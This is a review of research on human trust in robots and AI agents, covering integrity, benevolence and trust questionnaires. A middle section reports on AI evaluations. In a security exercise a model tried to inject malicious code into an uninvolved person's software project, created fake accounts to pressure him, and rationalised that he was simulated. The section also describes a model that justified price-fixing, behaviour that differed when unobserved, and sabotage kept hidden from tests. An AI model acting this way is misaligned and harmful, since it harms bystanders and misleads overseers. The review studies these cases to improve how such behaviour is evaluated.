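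Mark Ryan argues in *In AI We Trust* (2020) that AI cannot be trusted in this sense. He was responding to an expert group of the European Commission, which had proposed that people should establish a relationship of trust with AI. One account of trust requires the trustee to have emotions, and another requires that people can hold it responsible. Ryan holds that AI meets neither condition. He accepts that AI meets the conditions of a "rational" account, which treats trust as a reasoned bet on what the trustee will do, but he considers this a form of reliance rather than trust. He also warns that calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it.

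The objection to moral dimensions in a model of trust in machines can then be put in four steps:

1. Trust can be betrayed, while reliance can only be disappointed.
2. Only something with motives or commitments can betray anyone.
3. Machines have no motives or commitments.
4. People can therefore only rely on machines, and all that is left to assess is how reliable they are.

### How far the objection reaches

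Baier's examples show that people often use "trust" for something that can be betrayed. Researchers who model trust in robots mostly use the word more broadly. Mayer and colleagues define it as a willingness to be vulnerable, and a person can be vulnerable to a machine that cannot betray them. The objection still partly applies to their definition, because they also require the trustor to see the trustee as acting "with volition".

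The claim that betrayal needs motives or commitments combines two requirements, emotions and responsibility. A bank has no emotions, but customers could reasonably say that it had betrayed them if it broke a promise to protect their savings. Emotions therefore seem unnecessary, unless it is really the bank's staff who betrayed them. The bank does have responsibility, since a court can make it pay. Nobody can punish a robot in any way that matters to it, so Ryan's objection is stronger about responsibility than about emotions.

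Early trust researchers could safely say that autopilots had no motives. That is harder to say of AI agents that pursue a goal for hours, choose their own means and write out reasons for their choices. Nobody has shown that these agents feel motives, but they have something close to a motive if the word means whatever steers an agent towards an outcome and makes it try another route when the first is blocked. Such a motive may not be enough for betrayal, but it can make one machine more dangerous to rely on than another.

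The argument's last step is its weakest. Even if people can only rely on machines rather than trust them, they may need to know more than how often a machine succeeds. Baier's customers no longer trust the shopkeeper, but they still have reason to think about what he wants. His interest in profit protects them only while taking care is profitable, and they could not learn this from a record of safe groceries. Someone who relies on an AI agent likewise needs to know what it will do when its task conflicts with a rule or with someone's interests.

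### Designers, dispositions and attributions

One reply to the objection is that integrity and benevolence belong to the people behind the machine. Lee and See took this approach when they replaced the trustee's benevolence with the purpose its designers intended. On this view, a firefighter who relies on a search robot trusts the manufacturer not to hide the robot's faults and her own brigade not to send it where it will fail. Manufacturers and brigades can make promises and be held responsible for breaking them, so this reply also answers Ryan's worry about responsibility.

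But good intentions do not determine how a machine will act. A well-meaning developer can release a harmful system by mistake. The people behind a machine may also want different things. An assistant's developer may want it to give honest advice, while a shop that deploys it wants it to sell products. The developer's integrity is a reason to expect the machine to behave well, but the firefighter still has to find out whether it behaves as the developer hoped.

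A second answer treats integrity and benevolence as dispositions, with no claim about inner experience. Calling glass brittle means that it would break if someone hit it. Similarly, saying that a machine has integrity describes what it would do if, for example, breaking a rule would help it finish a task. Lerman and Dover's "emulated trust" also measured only behaviour.

Accepting this answer means giving up the idea that a machine can betray anyone. If a robot tends to break its rules, the firefighter has good reason to stop using it and to complain to the manufacturer, but resenting the robot would make little sense. Accepting the answer does not excuse the people responsible, just as an inspector who reports that a car's brakes fail on steep hills does not excuse the company that made them.

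Ryan could reply that a disposition to follow rules is just another kind of reliability. That is fair, but a record of completed tasks does not measure it. Two robots may find the same number of survivors, while only one reports truthfully which rooms it has searched. If Ryan accepts that the firefighter needs to know which robot reports truthfully, the remaining disagreement is about whether to call that disposition reliability or integrity.

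Whatever philosophers conclude, people also attribute character to machines, as the participants in *When Robots Say No* did when they doubted a robot's willingness. Others resist the idea, including some players of the supermarket game who were asked about benevolence. If such attributions affect what people do, a model of natural trust has to include them even when they are mistaken. This doesn't justify including them in artificial trust, because a robot choosing between two other robots learns nothing about their conduct from people finding one of them kind.

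### Performance trust and moral trust

The psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman include moral qualities in their account of trust without assuming that every machine has them. They divide trust into *performance trust*, trust that an agent is capable and reliable, and *moral trust*, trust that it is sincere, ethical or well disposed. Both can apply to robots as well as people, but some qualities may not apply to a particular robot, so their questionnaire lets people answer that a quality does not fit.

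Leaving a dimension out of a trust model has a different effect from giving it a low score. Suppose a model multiplies ability by benevolence, and a floor-cleaning robot scores 0.9 for ability. If the robot's benevolence is set to 0, trust is 0. If it is set to a neutral 0.5, trust is 0.45. If benevolence is left out, trust is 0.9, which is the sensible result for a machine that cannot favour or neglect anyone.

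Baier's account of trust suggests how to decide which dimensions apply to which machines. In her analysis, a person who trusts another entrusts them with something she values, usually with some discretion over how to look after it. A floor cleaner has almost no discretion, so moral dimensions hardly apply to it. A robot that decides which rooms to search first has some discretion, and an AI agent that can send emails and spend money has a lot.

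### Integrity across stakes and observation

For an artificial trustee, integrity can be defined as keeping to its stated principles whatever the stakes and whether or not anyone is watching. The principles might come from its developer, its instructions or its own answers to questions. The trustor must also find them acceptable, as Mayer and colleagues required for people.

To test this, a researcher has to vary the stakes and whether the machine is observed, and see whether either change makes it break its rules more often. In an invented example, two search robots have a rule to enter a room before reporting it clear. Each searches half its rooms in view of a firefighter and half alone.

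| | False reports when watched | False reports when alone | False reports overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Robot B | 2% | 14% | 8% |

Robot A may have a fault, such as a position sensor that sometimes records it as inside a room when it is still in the corridor. Robot B nearly always follows the rule when watched, so lack of skill is a poor explanation for its extra false reports, provided that the rooms it searched alone were no harder to enter. An overall error rate would not distinguish the two robots.

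The strongest evidence that a machine has integrity would be that it keeps a rule even when this makes it fail at its task and it has reason to think nobody will find out. Evidence against integrity would be that it breaks rules more often when the stakes are higher or nobody is watching, or that it acts against its own stated judgement. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported an example of a model acting against its stated judgement in September 2026. In a business test, Claude Fable 5 justified taking part in price-fixing, which it had earlier described as unethical.

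The same assessment found that another model, Claude Mythos 5, more readily acknowledged that its actions might have done harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers. A person who is frank only in private may have something to hide, and a similar difference in a machine's answers also counts against its integrity.

A machine that recognises a test is in effect being watched, so its good behaviour there is weak evidence of what it does elsewhere. Good behaviour when little is at stake is also weak evidence, as with the contractor who stays honest until a job is worth stealing from. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, similarly warns that a sophisticated model might sabotage work only when it is confident of success, and that the institute's tests might then miss it.

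### Benevolence when goals conflict

Benevolence can be defined as giving weight to the user's interests when they conflict with the machine's other goals. It can be measured only when there is such a conflict, because a robot that finds survivors quickly helps a firefighter even if it gives her interests no weight.

When there is a conflict, a researcher can estimate the weight from the robot's choices. Suppose the robot chooses the action with the highest value of:

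value to the task + *w* × value to the user

Here *w* is the weight the robot gives to the firefighter's interests. The robot can search one more room, which is worth 1 point to the task, or bring her a fresh air cylinder. If it searches the room, she loses some number of points because of the delay. The robot will bring the cylinder if *w* multiplied by her loss is more than 1. If it does so when she would lose 4 points but not when she would lose 2, *w* is between 0.25 and 0.5. A robot with *w* = 0 would go on searching however much she would lose.

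The competing goal may also be the developer's profit. If an assistant recommends a rival company's product because it suits the user better, that is evidence of benevolence, while steering her to a worse product from its own developer is evidence against it. A friendly tone is poor evidence because an assistant can adopt one whether or not it serves the user's interests. Ready agreement may even harm a user who needed to hear that her plan was bad.

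Goodwill alone does not make a trustee trustworthy. Baier describes a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it. He may mean well, but he has acted in an untrustworthy way, because the parents entrusted him with the child, not the decoration. An AI agent that cancelled its user's holiday to save her money would make the same mistake. A test of benevolence should therefore include cases where the machine can help only by exceeding what the user asked of it, and should fail the machine if it does so.

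The definition of benevolence also covers only the user, so a machine could be highly benevolent and still harm strangers for the user's benefit. If its principles protect strangers, such harm would count against its integrity.

### A security test in July 2026

In July 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In the most serious run, the model tried to get malicious code into a software project belonging to a real person with no connection to the exercise, and created fake accounts to pressure this person into accepting it. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and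 organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

UK AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models to prevent cyberattacks. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under permissive conditions to find out what they can do, including whether criminals could misuse them. The model had also been told to break into a simulated network. How often it misbehaved in this exercise is therefore a poor guide to how often it would do so in ordinary work.

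During the exercise, the model described the real people it targeted as simulated characters. If it had mistaken a person for part of the simulation, the failure would be one of perception, and so of ability. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at UK AISI tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They took a summary of the model's work from just before it submitted the code and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the person was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation, where it could do no harm. Separately, they asked it questions about the same situation.

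With about four clarifications, the model's answers usually described the attack as harmful and outside the exercise. But even with all 16, it carried on with the attack, or with preparations for it, in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

An explicit prohibition reduced the number of runs with an attack from 25 to 3, although the facts that made the attack wrong had not stopped the model most of the time. This suggests that the model gave some weight to direct orders but very little to the harm itself. A user who relied on such a model would have to foresee and forbid every harmful shortcut.

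Järviniemi and colleagues found further evidence that the model had not made an innocent mistake. When they asked whether the person was real, the model often gave invalid reasons, all of which supported the view that the person was simulated. Random errors would have supported both views. The model also gave invalid reasons more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a general lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think it probably served to complete the assigned task.

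They also suggest that the model's training in good conduct may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. Before blaming a person for such a gap, we would want to know whether it came from hypocrisy or poor training. Under the behavioural definition of integrity, we don't need to know, because the model's conduct departed from its stated judgement in either case. The gap does have limits, since Anthropic found in its September assessment of a different incident that the same model stopped once it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

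The case is weaker evidence about benevolence, because the person at risk was a stranger and not the model's user. UK AISI had an interest in keeping the exercise away from real people, but the model may not have treated that interest as part of its user's welfare.

### Better results from newer models

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios that offered a similar temptation. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. When a model did not try, they looked for an explanation in its written reasoning.

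| Model | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
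| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but only the Opus 5.5 result is much evidence of integrity. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack looked impractical, so it might go ahead if the attack were easier. The GPT-6 Astra result is also hard to interpret, because in 89 per cent of runs its reasoning stated that its tool results were fabricated. It may have acted differently than it would towards a real person.

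The table also shows why assessing the developer isn't enough. Anthropic made five of these models, and their rates range from 0 to 60 per cent. The company's intentions are unlikely to have changed that much between releases. A user who judged the models by Anthropic's goodwill would have had no reason to expect such different conduct.

The newer Claude models may have done better because they have more integrity or because they more often suspected they were being tested. They raised the possibility of an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as intended and respects its limits, much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from this suspicion.

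Anthropic reports that biased reasoning has become less common in its newer models and thinks changes in training may be part of the reason. But in the company's own simulation based on one of the other incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time.

Even the score of zero for Opus 5.5 leaves some uncertainty, because it comes from 300 runs. If the runs were independent, a model that attempted an attack 1 per cent of the time would have about a 5 per cent chance of making no attempt in 300 runs. The runs were not fully independent, since each scenario was used three times, so the true rate could be somewhat higher. More runs of the same kind would reduce this uncertainty, but they would not show how the model behaves when it has no reason to suspect a test. To learn that,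 researchers would need scenarios that the model cannot distinguish from real work, or records of its real work.

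## Whether people's ratings separate the dimensions and predict reliance

Researchers mostly use questionnaires to find out what people believe about a robot. A model of natural trust needs separate values for the robot's ability, integrity and benevolence if people judge them separately, but a single number is enough if all three ratings come from one overall impression.

Many studies of trust in robots measure it loosely. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (de Souza, Sousa and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 articles. Ten gave no definition of trust, nine used questions written just for that study, and only seven used a validated scale.

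### How a questionnaire finds dimensions

To build a trust questionnaire, researchers collect words that people associate with trust, such as "reliable" and "honest", and drop those that people understand in different ways. The remaining words are the questionnaire's *items*. A large group of people then rates an agent on every item. If two items measure the same quality, people who rate the agent highly on one should also rate it highly on the other.

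A statistic called Cronbach's alpha summarises how well a set of items hangs together. If *k* items have an average correlation of *r*, it is roughly:

α = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Four items with an average correlation of 0.5 give an alpha of 0.80, which most researchers consider good. But a high alpha does not show that the items measure something distinct, because any four items would have a high alpha if one overall impression determined every answer.

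*Factor analysis* addresses this by looking for a small number of underlying qualities that would explain the correlations among all the items. A related method, principal components analysis, combines the items into weighted sums called components. The largest component captures as much of the variation in people's ratings as possible, and each later one captures as much as possible of what is left. Researchers commonly keep only components with a size above 1, because a smaller one captures less variation than a single item.

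Suppose people rate a robot as reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. "Reliable" and "capable" correlate at 0.8, and so do "sincere" and "ethical". The number of components then depends on how strongly the two pairs correlate with each other:

| Correlation between the pairs | Largest component | Next component | Components kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.4 (60% of variation) | 1.2 (30%) | Two |
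| 0.6 | 3.0 (75%) | 0.6 (15%) | One |

In the lower row, people still connect "reliable" more closely with "capable" than with "sincere", but the rule keeps only one component. If each group had more items, the groups could overlap more before the rule merged them. A small number of components is therefore weak evidence that people make few distinctions. The analysis also cannot detect a quality that none of the items cover.

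### The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust

The best-known questionnaire that covers both performance trust and moral trust is the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, or MDMT. To develop it, Malle and Ullman (2023), in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, began with 62 words and asked people to place each one on a scale from trust that an agent can complete a task to trust that it will not put you at risk. They expected two groups of words but found four, which they labelled reliable, capable, ethical and sincere. In another study, people sorted 32 trust words into bins for these four qualities or a bin for words that fitted none. For the top words in each bin, 51 to 88 per cent of people agreed on where the word belonged.

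For the second version, 92 people sorted 41 terms into unlabelled groups. They could make two to six groups, and 74 per cent made at least four, although fewer would have been less work. They most often named the groups "moral", "competent", "honest", "dependable" and "caring". The "caring" groups supported adding a subscale for benevolence.

The HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024) lists the items in the first version of the measure, and *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) lists those in the second.

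| Kind of trust | First version (16 items) | Second version (20 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | *Reliable:* reliable, predictable, someone you can count on, consistent | *Reliable:* reliable, predictable, dependable, consistent |
| Performance | *Capable:* capable, skilled, competent, meticulous | *Competent:* competent, skilled, capable, meticulous |
| Moral | *Ethical:* ethical, respectable, principled, has integrity | *Ethical:* ethical, principled, moral, has integrity |
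| Moral | *Sincere:* sincere, genuine, candid, authentic | *Transparent:* transparent, genuine, sincere, candid |
| Moral | None | *Benevolent:* benevolent, kind, considerate, has goodwill |

The "transparent" subscale in the second version is mostly the old "sincere" subscale renamed. A high score means people find the robot frank, even if they don't understand how it works.

People rate each item from 0 ("Not at all") to 7 ("Very") or answer "Does Not Fit". Simpler robots get more "Does Not Fit" answers, especially on the moral items. But the option can distort averages. Suppose eight out of ten people say that the moral items do not fit a vacuum cleaner, and the other two rate it 6. If the researchers treat "Does Not Fit" as missing data, its average moral trust rating is 6, based only on the two people who were most willing to see it as a moral agent. A study should therefore report how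 many people chose "Does Not Fit".

People who sort "kind" and "skilled" into different groups may still not judge a particular robot's kindness and skill separately. Ullman and Malle tested this in *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* with 759 people and the first version of the questionnaire. Each person read about a robot in one of four roles, such as an airport security officer that picks suspicious travellers for pat-downs, and rated it on all 16 items. They then read how the robot was behaving a month later, when one of its qualities had improved or worsened, and rated it again. For example, a robot that had completed its task 7 times out of 10 now completed it all 10 times or only 4.

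Ratings of the robot as "reliable" and "capable" rose and fell together, and so did ratings of it as "ethical" and "sincere". If people had judged all four qualities separately, news about the robot's reliability would mainly have changed its ratings for reliability. An analysis of the changes in ratings kept two components, one with the eight performance items, which explained 35.2 per cent of the variation, and one with the eight moral items, which explained 29.4 per cent.

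The experiment tested capability and sincerity poorly. In the description meant to suggest lower capability, the robot acted only when a supervisor prompted it, which is a lack of initiative more than a lack of skill. New information about capability and sincerity hardly changed any of the ratings, so it is unclear whether people would distinguish these qualities if they had better evidence.

Malle and Ullman report clearer separation in Ullman's doctoral research on the second version. News about an agent's kindness changed ratings of benevolence more than it changed other ratings, and more than other news did. But when people simply rate an agent, the subscales often correlate above 0.50, and principal components analysis usually finds only two components. Malle and Ullman suggest that people may have finer concepts of trust than they use when judging a particular agent. They add that the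 analysis tends to merge correlated items, as with the four ratings above. Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database's *Multidimensional Measure of Trust* (2024) found no factor test or validity test in the paper on the second version, and noted that much of the detail is in Ullman's dissertation.

Most of this evidence comes from words and written descriptions, and *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) warns that a scale tested this way may not work in real interactions. *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) reports a small test with a real robot. After the robot did something meant to damage trust, moral trust fell (p = 0.003), while performance trust did not change significantly (p = 0.07). Technical problems left usable data from only 14 of the 24 participants. The two p-values are also poor evidence that the two kinds of trust changed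 by different amounts, because the researchers would have to test that difference directly.

A questionnaire that separates the dimensions may still not predict what people do. *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) compared people working with a robot partner to people working with a human partner. On average, people relied more on the robot than on the human (0.28 against 0.22) and rated it higher on the MDMT (3.87 against 3.31), but they rated their trust during the task higher with the human (3.66 against 3.30). These differences are small compared with the variation between participants. Group averages also do not show whether the people who rated their partner highest relied on it most.

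### A shorter scale for people and robots

*Mortal vs. Machine* (2025) proposes a questionnaire for comparing a person and a robot in the same job, such as a human forklift driver and a robotic forklift. People answer ten items on a scale from 1 to 7. Five measure ability, for example whether the agent "is very capable of performing their job". The other five measure *value congruence*, or how far the agent weighs goals and limits as the trustor would, for example whether its trade-offs match the trustor's own priorities.

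The paper uses value congruence in place of integrity, which it describes as too human a term for machines. Its example is a robot that delivers medicines on a children's ward. The robot never gets a dose wrong, but its route planner favours speed over quiet, so it keeps waking the children and the nurses override it. They would rate it high on ability and low on value congruence. A hospital with both scores would know to change the robot's priorities rather than its accuracy.

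The scale leaves out benevolence, on the grounds that current robots have no real goodwill and that many people reject such items when the trustee is a robot. *Mortal vs. Machine* cites experiments in which people marked nearly half of the "benevolence-type" items as not applicable to robots. Its example, "This robot is principled", would fall under integrity in most schemes, so this evidence counts against both dimensions. Leaving out benevolence also removes information about the human in the comparison. A warehouse worker may prefer a human driver because he looks out for her, and the ten items would not measure this.

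The paper proposes the two factors but collected no data, so they do not come from a factor analysis. Some items may not divide between the factors as intended. The paper assigns "is reliable" to ability and "applies consistent rules" to value congruence, but the MDMT puts "reliable" and "consistent" in the same subscale. The paper also distinguishes value congruence from fairness, yet one of its value congruence items is whether the agent is fair.

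### Competence and delegation

A 2011 meta-analysis by Peter Hancock and colleagues helped make performance the leading explanation of people's trust in robots. Manor, Parush and Erel, in *Trust Interplay*, cite it among their evidence that performance and reliability are the main influences on *cognitive trust*, the belief that a robot can do its job. They contrast this with *affective trust*, which rests on closeness and a sense that the robot will be supportive, and observe that most research on robots has concentrated on cognitive trust. A meta-analysis can only rank influences that earlier researchers studied, so this concentration limits what it can show. A later meta-analysis of 65 articles on trust in AI, cited by Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, found that both performance and humanlike qualities were associated with trust.

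*The Role of Robot Competence, Autonomy, and Personality on Trust Formation* (Cantucci, Marini and Falcone, 2025) provides more direct support. Falcone and Castelfranchi had earlier argued that trust is more than a probability of success. In the 2025 experiment, 373 Italian adults gave instructions online to a small humanoid robot and watched videos of it building a tower. The robot either succeeded or failed, moved only the pieces people asked for or moved extra ones unasked, and was either cheerful and polite or bored and grudging.

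Participants then rated the robot and said how much of a new tower they would let it build without guidance.

| Measure | Robot succeeded | Robot failed | Effect of personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust (1 to 6) | 4.61 | 2.96 | Not significant |
| Affective trust (1 to 6) | 3.86 | 3.10 | 4.01 if agreeable, 2.95 if disagreeable |
| Delegation (1 to 5) | 3.91 | 2.64 | Not significant |

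Cantucci and colleagues then estimated how well each kind of trust predicted delegation. The coefficient was 0.345 for cognitive trust (p < 0.001) and 0.011 for affective trust (p = 0.902). People liked the agreeable robot more, but this did not lead them to delegate more work.

This is good evidence that a pleasant manner matters less than success when people delegate a simple task. It is weaker evidence that integrity and benevolence matter less. The affective items covered friendliness, pleasantness, protectiveness and synergy, but not honesty. The cognitive items included "task alignment" and "adherence to instructions", which concern what the robot is trying to do as well as its skill. Participants also read in the delegation question that the robot understood their goal, which removed one of the main reasons to worry about a partner's aims.

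Personality did affect delegation in combination with the other two qualities. When the agreeable robot acted on its own initiative, delegation averaged 4.15 if it had succeeded and 2.16 if it had failed. When it did only what people asked, the averages were 3.27 and 3.03, so competence made little difference. Cantucci and colleagues assigned competence at random, so its effect on delegation is causal. The relationship between cognitive trust and delegation is less certain because they only measured cognitive trust. In their model, a little over half of competence's effect on delegation did not pass through the cognitive trust ratings.

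None of these robots gave people much reason to suspect bad intentions. Zheng, Wang and Pinto (2023), in *When Does Competence Matter?*, studied trust in general and found that competence raises trust only when the trustee's character seems good. This is sensible, because a skilled trustee with opposed aims could do more harm. If people treat robots the same way, experiments with harmless robots will show a strong effect of competence but won't show that this effect depends on character.

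### An attentive robot that gives wrong answers

In *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025) got a different result with a robotic dog. Eighty students each took turns with the dog searching an outdoor area for cubes that would help them decipher a code. In the competent condition, the dog found useful cubes. In the less competent condition, it found only one useful cube, and its other searches turned up useless cubes or nothing. In the attentive condition, it followed the student, did a "happy dance" when the student found a useful cube and lowered its head when the student did not. In the inattentive condition, it kept its distance and ignored what the student found.

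The students then solved nine visual reasoning puzzles after seeing the dog's answer to each. The dog got five of the harder ones wrong, and Manor and colleagues counted how often students chose the same wrong answer. Students who had worked with the less competent dog copied its mistakes more often if it had been attentive (p = 0.05). Those whose dog had been less competent but attentive copied it about as often as students who had worked with a competent dog. Questionnaire ratings of cognitive trust followed the same pattern, with stronger statistical support (p < 0.001 for the interaction between competence and attentiveness).

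The interviews did too:

| Dog in the search task | Share reporting high cognitive trust |
|---|---|
| Competent and attentive | 72% |
| Competent and inattentive | 68% |
| Less competent and attentive | 68% |
| Less competent and inattentive | 30% |

The 80 students were in four groups, so each of these percentages comes from about 20 people. The result for copied answers is borderline. The interviewers also asked about trust after the students had filled in a questionnaire on it.

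Attentiveness clearly affected the students' trust in a way that a record of finding cubes would not predict, but they gave different reasons for it. Some took it as a sign of ability. One said that the dog "sensed me", which showed "how sophisticated it is". Following a person over rough ground does take skill, so these students may still have been judging capability, using different evidence. For others, trust depended more on their relationship with the dog. They felt that it made mistakes just as they did, or that they could count on it even if it was sometimes wrong.

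The reason may not matter for a model of natural trust, since attentiveness improves the prediction either way. But attentiveness also led the students to follow wrong answers. An attentive manner could likewise help a warehouse robot keep its co-workers' trust after errors that should reduce it. Manor and colleagues present this as a benefit when a robot errs only occasionally, but it would also make a persistent fault harder to notice.

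The experiments conflict on whether competence affects affective trust. It did in the study by Cantucci and colleagues, but not in the experiment with the dog or in *Trust Interplay*, where a robot resembling a desk lamp answered puzzles beside 30 students. Seven of the ten who saw it answer correctly said they would trust its solution to a difficult task, compared with one of the ten who saw it mostly fail. Only one of the 30 said they would trust it to be there when they needed support. An effect on affective trust would be hard to detect when almost everyone gives the lowest answer.

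### Distinct judgements or one general impression

High correlations between ratings have two common explanations. People may form separate judgements that happen to go together, or they may form one general impression that influences every answer, which psychologists call a halo effect. The study by Mao and colleagues gives enough detail to compare these explanations.

In July 2026, 270 American Reddit users saw an AI assistant beside a post about COVID-19 vaccines. The assistant showed some users a summary and others a summary with topic tags and a fact-check. Some also saw a short explanation of its output. They then rated how intelligent and how personlike the assistant was, along with its ability, integrity and benevolence. The table shows how strongly the intelligence and personlikeness ratings were each associated with these last three kinds of trust when the statistical model included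 both.

| Kind of trust | Seeing the assistant as intelligent | Seeing it as personlike |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | 0.651 | 0.015 |
| Integrity | 0.493 | 0.071 |
| Benevolence | 0.364 | 0.335 |

A value of 0.651 means that people who rated intelligence one standard deviation higher rated ability 0.651 standard deviations higher. All the values except 0.015 and 0.071 were significant.

Perceived intelligence was associated with integrity and benevolence, even though an intelligent assistant is not necessarily honest. The wording of the intelligence scale may partly explain this, because on one of its five items people rated the assistant from irresponsible to responsible, which is partly a moral judgement. On another they rated its competence, so some of the strong association between perceived intelligence and ability came from overlap between the two measures.

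The three trust ratings also correlated with one another, at 0.670 for ability and integrity, 0.617 for integrity and benevolence, and 0.514 for ability and benevolence. A single general impression could produce these correlations. If it correlated at about 0.75 with ability, 0.90 with integrity and 0.69 with benevolence, multiplying each pair of values would give roughly the reported figures. Mao and colleagues found that a model with separate dimensions fitted their data well, but this does not rule out a general impression underlying those dimensions.

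The ratings of how personlike the assistant seemed provide a test of the idea. If they were related to trust only through the general impression, they should correlate most with integrity, the dimension closest to that impression. They would have to correlate at about 0.70 with the general impression to match their observed correlation with benevolence, and the predictions below follow from that value.

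| Kind of trust | Predicted correlation with personlike | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Integrity | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Benevolence | 0.48 (set to match) | 0.48 |

The predictions for ability and integrity are about twice what Mao and colleagues observed. A general impression may explain much of the overlap, but ratings of benevolence must also reflect something distinct. This could be a real judgement about whose interests the assistant serves, or a willingness to describe software in human terms. Someone who agrees that the assistant "has its own intentions" may find it easier to agree that it has their "best interests in mind".

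Many people can also judge the dimensions differently even when the correlation between them is strong. If people's judgements follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.67 means that 27 per cent of those who rate the assistant's ability above the median rate its integrity below the median. A single trust score would misdescribe these people, and their reliance would best show whether integrity matters. Research on trust in institutions also supports keeping the dimensions separate. *The dimensionality of trust relevant constructs in four institutional domains*, which covered the police and local government among others, found that the best-fitting models had a separate factor for each construct.

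Correlations from a single survey cannot show which judgement came first. People may infer honesty from intelligence, or they may think an assistant more intelligent because they already trust it. A habit of agreeing with survey statements would also raise all the correlations. Mao and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They randomly assigned only the number of functions and the explanation, and neither reliably affected any of the three kinds of trust. They also did not measure whether anyone relied on the assistant.

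Experiments that change one quality at a time provide stronger evidence, but if ratings of another quality also change, the cause may still be unclear. Someone who learns that a security robot ignores procedures may reasonably expect it to be less reliable too, without any halo effect, in which a general impression shapes ratings of specific qualities. To distinguish reasonable inference from a halo effect, researchers could give people firm evidence about both qualities. Suppose participants know from an independent audit that a robot has reported truthfully in each of 1,000 rooms. If they then see it fail to climb the stairs, they have no good reason to think it less honest. If they rate it as less honest anyway, a halo effect is the likelier cause.

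Testing whether ratings predict reliance requires measuring behaviour too. Malle and Ullman suggest judging the subscales by how well they predict outcomes, since correlated ratings can have different effects. Xie and colleagues did this in a drone experiment for one non-capability dimension, perceived intention, and found that it improved predictions of delegation. A similar test for integrity would need two robots with equal records of success, one of which had given a false report, and participants who could lose something by relying on the wrong one.

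## What happens when human and robot partners break trust in the same way

Gene Alarcon and colleagues at the US Air Force Research Laboratory have run experiments similar to this one. A partner lets participants down for different reasons, but they always lose the same amount of real money. The partner is a person for some participants and a robot for others, so the experiments can also show whether people judge robots by the standard they apply to each other.

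### Two predictions about machines

Alarcon (2021) sets out two rival predictions in *Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions*. The *social-actor hypothesis* is that people respond to machines with habits they have learned from dealing with people. Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon, who developed it, reviewed experiments in which people were polite to computers and applied gender stereotypes to them, but said afterwards that computers have no feelings. If this hypothesis is right, a robot should lose as much trust as a person for breaking the same promise.

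The unique-agent hypothesis predicts that people react differently when a machine breaks their trust than when a person does. Many people expect automation to be almost free of errors, so a machine's error disappoints them more. Ewart de Visser and colleagues had participants guess the next number in a pattern with advice from a computer, an avatar or a person. Participants trusted the computer most at first, but their trust in it fell fastest when the advice became less reliable.

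A machine's motives might count for less than a person's, because a robot does what its designers built it to do. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments by César Hidalgo and colleagues, who concluded that people generally judge humans by their intentions and machines by their results. In one dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill a group of people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it towards a smaller group. Participants blamed a human for pulling the lever and a robot for not pulling it.

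The idea that people hold robots to a separate standard doesn't clearly predict how they will react to a breach of integrity, such as a broken promise. They should judge a person more harshly if the broken promise shows bad intent, but a robot more harshly if it shows inconsistency, because they expect machines to be consistent. Alarcon's group treated integrity as consistency and predicted that the robot would lose more trust.

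### An investment game with equal losses

In the group's first experiment, published as *Exploring the differential effects of trust violations in human-human and human-robot interactions* (Alarcon, Gibson and colleagues, 2021), the partner returned less money than promised. Trust fell, and the drop did not differ significantly between human and robot partners. But the partner always performed the task equally well, so the experiment could not show whether people judge a machine's errors more harshly than a human's.

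Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues (2022) introduced errors by human and robot partners in *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions*. Each of the 44 participants played a banker who started with $50 and lent a runner between $1 and $13 per round. The runner promised a return, earned money by collecting boxes in a virtual maze, and then decided how much to send back. The banker could watch from above and count the boxes, but could not see how much the runner had earned. The runner was either a person in another room or a NAO, a small humanoid robot, on the participant's desk. The human and robot runners used the same recorded moves.

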